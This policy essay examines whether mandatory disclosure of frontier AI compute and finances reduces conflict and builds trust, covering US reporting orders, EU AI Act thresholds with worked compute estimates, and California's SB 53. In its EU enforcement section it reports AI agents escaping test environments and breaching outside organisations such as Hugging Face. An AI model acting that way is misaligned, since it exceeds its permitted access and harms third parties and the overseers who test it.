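# Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI compute and finances: does publication alone reduce conflict and build trust?

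## What would be disclosed, to whom, and how disclosure is supposed to work

Under mandatory disclosure, a government requires companies to report facts about themselves, expecting that other people will use the facts and that the companies will change in response. Since the 1930s, the United States has required it of companies that sell shares to the public. Governments are now extending the method to frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models with more computing power than a legal threshold. The disclosures considered here cover how much computing these companies do and what they spend, earn and owe.

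*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that openness about how AI companies operate is necessary for corporate governance, for limiting harm to society and for competition. Some also hope that publication will calm the disputes around AI and give people reason to trust the companies building it. AI disclosure rules are too new to have much of a record on either point, and the record of older disclosure rules is mixed. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies in the United States and abroad and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended readers.

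### The figures at issue

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that computers perform to produce a model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024. Extra duties under EU law begin at 10^25, about seventeen times as much, and California's law starts at 10^26. A developer's total depends on which work the rules count. According to Wan and colleagues, IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which $2 million went on the final pre-training run and the rest on preparing data, searching for good settings and refining the model afterwards. Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses, reported a cost of $7–8 million, including $6 million for compute. A rule that counted only the final run would cover most of Writer's spending but only a fifth of IBM's.

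Computing capacity is the stock of chips and data centres that a company owns or rents, whatever it uses them for. A compute commitment is a contract to buy future capacity, and the buyer often has to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. A company can place some of these obligations in a separate legal entity, so that they do not appear in its own accounts (off-balance-sheet financing). Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, recall that Enron and WorldCom already had to publish quarterly earnings in the 1990s, and met investors' expectations by moving large expenses off the balance sheet. A rule that covers only spending and revenue would let AI companies do the same with compute commitments.

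| Figure | A citizen could learn | An investor could learn | A regulator could learn | A rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The rough scale of a model | Whether each new model needs far more computing than the last | Whether a legal duty applies | How large a run it took to reach a known level of performance |
| Computing capacity | Where demand for power and water will arise | How much the company can train and sell | Which companies could soon cross a threshold | How soon a competitor could train something bigger |
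| Spending | How much goes to safety work, if the company breaks it out | How fast the company uses up cash | Whether safety staff and security keep pace with growth | The price of keeping up |
| Revenue | Which customers the company depends on | Whether the business can cover its costs | Whether one company dominates a market | Which products are worth copying |
| Commitments | Whether a local project is likely to go ahead | What the company owes if demand disappoints | Which lenders and suppliers would suffer if it failed | How much future capacity is already spoken for |

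The last column shows the main drawback of publishing. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in computing may see it as a core competitive advantage and deliberately withhold information about it.

### Who receives them

Public disclosure lets anyone read the figures. Under regulator-only reporting, a public authority receives them and keeps them confidential, which protects commercial secrets but leaves everyone else relying on the authority. The authority therefore needs regulatory capacity, meaning enough staff, expertise, legal powers and money to check the reports and act on them. American agencies worked this way for most of the twentieth century, collecting vast amounts of data for expert use. Most of that information, as Fung and colleagues put it, "made a one-way trip to Washington or state capitals" and stayed in the files.

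Tiered disclosure gives the public a summary, accredited experts more detail under conditions of confidentiality, and the regulator everything. This keeps the most sensitive details from rivals, but readers of the summary still have to trust that the experts are competent and independent.

Published data and official powers can also reinforce each other. Mortgage lending in the United States is probably the best example. A federal law of 1975, which Congress strengthened in 1989, makes banks publish their lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Local groups used the data to build public cases against particular banks and to negotiate with them, and regulators considered the same data when banks asked permission to merge. Fung and colleagues rate this system as highly effective. A legal review, *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, reaches a compatible conclusion about environmental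 disclosure rules, which it finds often fail to change behaviour. Those that work through legal mechanisms show more promise than those that rely on persuasion or market pressure. If that carries over to AI, the effect of disclosure will depend a good deal on whether anyone with authority has to act on the data.

### Which conflicts

"Conflict" here covers several kinds of open dispute, and a figure that helps in one may be useless in another.

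Residents quarrel with the builders of data centres over electricity, water, noise and land. Wan and colleagues note that data centre construction has contributed to higher energy prices and that the environmental impact of AI has become a divisive subject. A town council in such a dispute needs local figures, and a national total for training compute would hardly help it. Investors quarrel with companies, usually in court, over losses that the accounts did not show, and disclosure of commitments matters most in those cases. The wider public's dispute with developers is more diffuse, covering safety, jobs and the concentration of power, and it plays out in elections, protests and legislation. Developers also compete for customers and states for advantage, and each wants to know how far along its rivals are.

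Some of these disputes rest partly on ignorance. If residents fear that a data centre will drain the local aquifer, a credible figure for its water use could show that the fear is unfounded, but it could also confirm it. Where people agree on the facts but disagree about who should bear the burden, there is no obvious reason why publication would resolve the dispute. Rivalry is even harder to reduce through disclosure, because those who learn that a competitor is ahead may slow down and negotiate, or they may spend more.

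### From publication to effect

Fung and colleagues call the steps from a disclosure rule to a result an "action cycle". The rule compels a company to publish new information. Users, such as customers, investors, residents or voters, notice the information, understand it, decide that it bears on a choice they face, and change what they do. The company then notices the change, works out why it happened and alters its own conduct.

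They also distinguish between a policy having effects and being effective. It has effects when people behave differently because of it, but it is effective only when the new behaviour serves its purpose. American nutrition labels, for example, aimed to reduce heart disease and cancer. A shopper who used them to choose cookies low in calories but high in saturated fat was responding to the label without serving that aim.

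Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example. In 1997, Los Angeles County adopted a system under which inspectors score each restaurant on a 100-point checklist, deducting points for things like rodent droppings and unwashed hands, and the restaurant must post the resulting A, B or C in its window. Diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, and they need no training to read it. If enough diners avoid a restaurant with a C, the owner loses money and has a reason to clean the kitchen. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that hygiene improved.

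Any step in this process can fail, starting with the grade itself. The Transparency Policy Project, a Harvard research group that Fung, Graham and Weil direct, reports some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient over time, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Grade inflation makes the grades less useful because diners can't use an A to choose between restaurants when nearly all of them have one.

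A grade can also be accurate but go unseen. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study run with the City of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut intentions by a further 9%, so both where the information appeared and how it was presented made a difference. For more complicated data, readers usually need a journalist, analyst, auditor or civic group to turn it into something they can act on. These intermediaries make mistakes too. When American factories began reporting their toxic emissions in pounds, journalists widely treated pounds as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters", which encouraged managers to cut total weight rather than the most harmful chemicals. Training compute is easy to misread in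 a similar way, because it measures the computation used to train a model and is only a loose guide to what the model can do.

A diner who sees a restaurant's C grade may still have nowhere else to eat. Fung and colleagues make the same point about labels on hazardous substances at work, which have had little impact partly because workers have few other jobs to go to and little power to change the one they have. Disclosure can also lead to conflict when people act on it in ways that nobody intended. Laws that make the addresses of convicted sex offenders public were meant to make neighbours more watchful, but some neighbours carried out vigilante attacks.

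Finally, the owner may misread the message and train staff in hand-washing when customers were worried about rats. Owners in San Francisco seem to have responded correctly, since an alert made a restaurant less likely to receive a second one. Companies sometimes respond before the public does. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic emissions nearly a year before the first figures came out, presumably because they could guess the reaction. So a disclosure rule may do some good even if few people read the disclosures, provided that companies expect somebody to read them.

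It is much less certain than it once seemed that Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades made people healthier. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found this figure cited in 61% of the debates they identified about adopting such grades. They then extended the original five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. The original method produced nearly the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their result when Los Angeles is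 compared with central and Northern California, but concede that the decline is insignificant when it is compared with the rest of Southern California.

That comparison seems appropriate, given where the outbreak was. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and consumer demand, so the grades probably did have effects. Advocates of disclosure have treated this case as their model, but the health benefit, which was the purpose of the policy, remains unproven.

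Compute figures for AI models are harder for the public to use than a hygiene grade in a restaurant window. A citizen who reads that a model took 10^26 operations has no obvious decision to base on the number and no everyday sense of whether it is high. Investors can make better use of disclosures because they can sell their shares, analysts read the accounts for them, and auditors and a securities regulator check the numbers. The same publication probably wouldn't work equally well for both groups.

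### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on someone else, and trustworthiness is whether that reliance is deserved. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for two decades that public debate confuses the two, and that "more trust" is a poor goal. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who defrauded investors of billions of dollars over almost two decades. His clients trusted him but had no way to see that he did not deserve it. O'Neill argues that the sensible aim is well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, which requires judging whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand.

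Transparency does only part of this work, because it is "only a matter of putting content in the public domain". O'Neill grants that it creates some incentive to meet expected standards. But people with little time or knowledge often cannot access, follow or assess the content, and she concludes that they need actual communication instead. She had gone further in *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, arguing that transparency certainly destroys secrecy but may do little to limit deception, and may even encourage it. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, quotes her warning that people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". A developer that expects journalists, litigants and competitors to read its report has a strong reason to make it bland.

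The lectures also include a historical argument, which I think is the weaker part of her case if read as evidence about trust itself.

The historical argument in the lectures is weaker. In the excerpts that make up *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), O'Neill observes that British public bodies faced ever more audits, targets and league tables in the same years that reports of mistrust grew, and she suspects that these were the wrong kinds of accountability. The timing alone cannot show that, and O'Neill thinks poorly of the polls behind the reports. People tell pollsters that they distrust an industry but keep buying its products, and she takes their conduct as the better evidence when they have alternatives. Conduct shows little about trust when people have no alternative, as with residents who draw power from the same grid as a data centre. Any claim that disclosure has raised or lowered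 these residents' trust therefore deserves a close look at how that trust was measured.

Her distinction also matters for judging disclosure rules. If a developer's accounts reveal that it has been careless or misleading, trust in it ought to fall, and a drop in surveyed trust would then count as a success for the rule.

### What developers publish when little obliges them

Few rules in 2025 required AI companies to publish any of these figures, so what they did publish roughly indicates what they are willing to release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the compute for its final training run, and gives a point for each adequate answer. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the result. Seven companies prepared their own reports.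 For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public documents. A point does not establish that an answer is correct, and on some indicators a company can earn one by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it.

Companies scored an average of 26% on the nine indicators for compute, which include energy use, carbon emissions and water use. IBM and Writer scored 100%, and the other eleven companies averaged 12%. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each earned one point, for naming the provider of their computing power, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to other businesses, disclosed the compute used for the final training run or the cost of building their models. The Index has no indicator for company revenue, total computing capacity or compute commitments, so it covers only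 part of what the new rules might require companies to disclose.

The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that drop must come from a harder test, since Wan and colleagues replaced or revised all but nine of the indicators. AI21 Labs is clearer evidence of reduced disclosure, because it published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

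Developers also disclosed the least about compute for the models that probably used the most of it. Disclosure would have mattered most for these models, which are also the most likely to exceed the thresholds in European and Californian law. The ranking is uncertain because it rests on outside estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the developers have not published the totals that would confirm it.

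## Compute reports to governments: the US reporting order and the EU AI Act

The United States and the European Union have both required AI developers to tell officials, but not the public, how much computing they do. The US requirement lasted less than fifteen months. The EU requirement has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce it until a year later.

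### The American order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups: companies that were developing, or showed that they intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", and anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The order defined such a model as a broadly applicable one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and strong performance at tasks that threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the trained parameters (the model's "weights"), how they protected the training process and weights from attack, and the results of red-team tests, in which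 testers try to find dangerous flaws. Those with computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind could be dangerous. A computing cluster was covered if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

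The order also required the Commerce Department to draft rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. Those reports would have given the government a second account, from the seller, of the computing those customers used.

The order relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. This was quicker than passing a new law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

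In September 2024 the Bureau proposed to follow this single survey with quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). A company would email the Bureau if it had done a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that fell below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting. The Bureau estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For fifteen companies, the most it expected to cover, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

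The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster by raising the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the condition that the machines share a data centre. Dropping that condition would have made it harder to avoid reporting by spreading machines over several buildings.

The Federal Register notice contains very little about the results of the January survey, and gives neither the number of respondents nor any totals. More than seven months after surveying the companies, the Bureau put the number above the thresholds at "between zero and 15". It cited a public tracker by Epoch AI for its statement that the threshold exceeded virtually every model then in use. The Bureau may well have known more than it printed, because the Defense Production Act forbids it to publish such answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence. But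 the public could have learned more about who was training large models from Epoch than from the government.

According to the notice, officials would use the survey to judge whether the armed forces and their suppliers could rely on these models, whether companies guarded them well enough against theft, and whether the government needed to stimulate their development. The notice documents no decisions that resulted from the survey, and none of the listed purposes involves informing the public.

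The quarterly rule was still only a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the instruction on which the rule was based. Nobody outside government had seen the reports, so nobody outside was using them. By contrast, local groups and bank regulators rely on American mortgage lending data. The compute reporting requirement was probably easier to abolish because it had no such users, although a new president could have revoked it anyway.

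Trump's own June 2026 order on advanced AI took a voluntary approach. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a framework through which developers could engage with the government before releasing a model, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

### What the EU requires

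The EU's AI Act is legislation, so no single office-holder can revoke it. It uses compute to decide first whether a model is "general-purpose" and then whether it carries "systemic risk", meaning risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission makes exceptions for narrow systems, such as a model that only transcribes speech, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but accepts it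 because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

The higher threshold is in *Article 51* of the EU AI Act itself. A model whose training used more than 10^25 operations in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise, and the Commission must adjust the number when technology makes it out of date. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII that let the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training stand in for the number of operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The compute figure therefore serves mainly to determine which companies have these heavier duties.

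A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of expecting that it will. The notice includes the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so a notice can arrive before the model exists.

Providers of general-purpose models also keep technical documentation. Annex XI to the Act requires it to state the computing resources used in training (for instance, the number of operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. *Energy and resource efficiency*, published by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a provider that does not know the energy figure can estimate it from the computing resources. An estimate made this way is not independent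 evidence, because a provider that understated its compute would understate its energy as well. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) reports that negotiators weakened the Act's environmental provisions over successive drafts, particularly on the energy that models consume in use after training.

Most of this information is not made public. Providers give documentation to companies that build products on their models and, on request, to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. They have to publish a summary of the content they used for training, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Providers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations must record the compute figure, but it may stay in their files until an official asks for it.

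### How to count compute

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes two ways of estimating training compute that the Commission accepts. The architecture-based method uses the size of the model and the amount of data, and the hardware-based method uses the chips and how long they ran.

Take a language model with 2 × 10^11 (200 billion) active parameters that learns from 3 × 10^13 (30 trillion) tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads. Many models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and "active" refers to those. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The Commerce proposal counted them the same way. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. That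 gives roughly six operations for every parameter and token, so with N parameters and D tokens:

6 × N × D = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

For the hardware estimate, suppose the developer has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of this. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, and the run takes 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days. It uses 25 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing costs about $50 million, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments.

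A regulator can use each method to check the other. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run would have to guess the utilisation. At 30% the total would be 2.7 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 4.5 × 10^25. The estimate is imprecise, but both figures are well above the EU threshold. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 to stay below it would have to explain why its expensive chips had run at a tenth of their capacity. Invoices from a cloud company would make that figure even harder to defend.

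Suppose the developer then continues with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at many problems and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If this takes another 7 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26. On the same chips at the same utilisation, the extra training would add about 101 days and $97 million.

The extra work doesn't change the model's status under the EU threshold, because the model had already passed 10^25 and Article 51 counts the cumulative total. In the United States, it could have determined whether the company had to report. Executive Order 14110 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including this one. The Commerce proposal covered any "training run" above that number. It defined training to include reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it did not specify whether a company should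 add successive stages together. If the two stages counted as separate runs, neither would reach 10^26. The developer's cluster wouldn't trigger a report either, because its theoretical maximum of 2 × 10^19 operations a second is a fifth of the threshold for clusters. California's frontier AI law also starts at 10^26, so the question of what to count remains even though the federal order is no longer in force.

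Compute for reinforcement learning is also difficult to count, because much of it goes into generating the attempts a model learns from and only part into adjusting the model's parameters. A rule that counted only the adjustments could miss a large share of the compute. According to PPC Land, the EU's guidelines are broader and count all compute that contributes directly to changes in the parameters, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

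The developer that finishes a model may also be a different company from the one that began it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company that carried out all of the reinforcement learning would far exceed that amount. A company that used 1.1 × 10^25 operations would have no provider's duties, even though it used more compute than the EU's threshold for the total training compute of a systemic-risk model.

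### Seven principles for the count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, try to settle such questions before developers can exploit them. They were responding in part to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches of a project. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let developers omit much of their work.

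Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which reported a cost of less than $6 million for its V3 model. V3 had learned partly from R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model, and the $6 million excluded R1's training cost, which DeepSeek did not report. The figure may have been accurate for the work it covered, but it would have misled anyone who compared it with a competitor's whole budget.

The seven principles are below, each with the purpose the paper gives for it and what it would mean for the worked example's model under a threshold of 10^26.

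| Principle | Purpose | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count all the technical costs and compute of a project | Close loopholes | The reinforcement learning counts, and so would a "teacher" model or an abandoned first attempt |
| 2. Leave out open resources that the developer obtained free from others | Keep the count practical and focus on proprietary work | A developer that began with another company's open model would count only 7 × 10^25. A base model that it had recently released itself could still count, so it could not escape by publishing half-finished work |
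| 3. Leave out work that serves only to reduce risks to society | Avoid discouraging safety work | If a tenth of the reinforcement learning only taught the model to refuse criminal requests, the total would fall to 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold |
| 4. Accept reasonable estimates | Keep the count practical | If the developer bought training text from another company's closed model, it could estimate the compute behind it from the market price of computing |
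| 5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check | Transparency and accountability | The developer would have to justify leaving out that tenth |
| 6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute | Close loopholes | Human-written data in place of machine-generated data would lower the compute but raise the cost, so the cost threshold could still catch the model |
| 7. Update thresholds and standards regularly | Keep up with technology | If new methods produced an equally capable model with half the operations, regulators could lower the threshold |

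Only the full count, the separate thresholds and the exception for a developer's own recent releases are explicitly meant to close loopholes. The exemption for safety work opens a loophole, because developers can pass off work on capabilities as work on safety. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this "safetywashing" and rely on the itemised report to expose it. So even a good accounting standard depends on regulatory capacity.

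The EU's rules follow some of this advice. They count fine-tuning and synthetic data, and they allow estimates if the provider explains its method. But they have no separate cost threshold, and cost is only one of the criteria for designating a model. Abandoned training runs also seem not to count, because they contribute nothing to the final model's parameters. The paper is a set of proposals and does not measure how much gaming occurs under any existing law.

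### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, it has also recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. Before the powers began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's president urging her to use them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

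The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some covered safety, security, external evaluation and how providers monitor models after release, and went to companies the Commission did not name. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published their summaries of training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq's account of the requests mentions neither compute nor energy.

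By then two incidents had changed the discussion. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission would not comment at the time on which versions of the models were available in the EU.

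In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It had not fined either company.

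It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that a developer is still testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this dispute. A Commission official read the Act more broadly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. If the courts disagree with the official, the Commission could know how much computing went into a dangerous model but be unable to act until the developer releases it.

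Enforcement may also cause a dispute. President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension. Keeping the compute figures confidential does not prevent this, because the dispute is about who may regulate American companies.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Some of the information governments requested should not be public. The American reports covered the locations of large clusters, the defences around model weights and the results of model tests related to biological weapons, all useful to an attacker. The quarterly rule would also have required companies to report their plans for the following six months, which a competitor could have used to time its own training. A company may also be franker with an official who must keep its answers confidential than in a published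 report.

These arguments are much weaker for the total training compute of a model already on the market. IBM and Writer have published such totals without obvious harm, and Epoch AI estimates them for many developers that have not. A rival could still learn something from a precise figure about how efficiently a company trains its models. But both governments protect this number in the same way as far more sensitive material, and I can find no reason for this in either set of rules.

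When reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator checks the figures or just files them. O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness applies to the regulator as much as to the company. A citizen who trusts a developer because the AI Office supervises it needs some evidence that the supervision is competent, and confidential reports don't provide it. The American survey is the clearest example, because the public notice would read the same whether or not officials made good use of the answers.

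The EU's first requests allow a rough comparison between public and confidential duties. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary of its training content, and the Commission pursued more than 30 companies that had not. Copyright holders can use those summaries, so they have a reason to complain when one is missing. Compute figures are confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether one is missing or wrong. The comparison proves little, since the AI Office may have started with the breaches that were easiest to find, but making breaches easier to find is an advantage of publication. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic also followed incidents that the companies had disclosed publicly.

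Outsiders also have few ways to prompt a check. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains, so a resident or investor who suspected a false compute figure could not use it. Companies that build products on a model can complain through a separate channel. A provider's employees and contractors, who are probably the people most likely to know that a figure is false, can report anonymously.

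The Act's Advisory Forum, which includes both companies and civil-society groups, provides limited scrutiny. On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the forum on enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Forum members could ask how often officials check compute figures and what they do about errors, and the AI Office could answer without revealing any company's figures.

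## California's frontier AI law and the bills that follow it

The American and European rules sent compute figures to officials and gave the public very little information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives the public more. Since 1 January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish how they manage their models' most serious risks, and all frontier developers to report serious incidents privately to a state office. The law covers companies based on their compute and revenue, but does not require them to publish either figure.

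SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, build in an emergency shutdown and accept clearer liability for harm (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to a common standard and independent parties can test their claims. SB 53 followed three months later. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch".

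The report and the law both treat disclosure as a way to build trust. The Legislature's findings in SB 53 say that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% felt worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% felt optimistic or excited, and they suggest that careful policy could calm the worried. Because the survey measured feelings about the technology, it is a poor baseline for judging whether people trust the companies, and it doesn't show whether the companies deserve trust.

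### Who has to report, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which settles a question the federal reporting proposal left open. The model in the earlier worked example, with a total of 1.06 × 10^26, therefore brings its developer under the law. The text does not mention abandoned runs or the computing that produces synthetic training data, so a developer close to the threshold could still dispute whether these count.

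| What the developer provides | Which developers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers | The public | At or before release |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, within that report | Large ones only | The public | At or before release |
| Safety framework | Large ones only | The public | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days |
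| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Summary of assessed risks from using models inside the company | Large ones only | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

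The basic transparency report is modest, covering the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The safety framework is more substantial. A large developer must explain how it decides that a model could be dangerous, when it brings in outside evaluators, how it secures the model's weights and how it would respond to an incident. These explanations concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident in which it helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

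Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, compared with a maximum of at least 3% of turnover under the EU's AI Act. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million has to report a serious incident but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

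### The two figures that stay private

The law does not require developers to publish their training compute or revenue, or to report these figures to the state. A company that files a required transparency report in effect discloses that it used more than 10^26 operations and, if it adds risk summaries, that its revenue exceeds $500 million. Readers learn whether the company is above or below each threshold, but not by how much.

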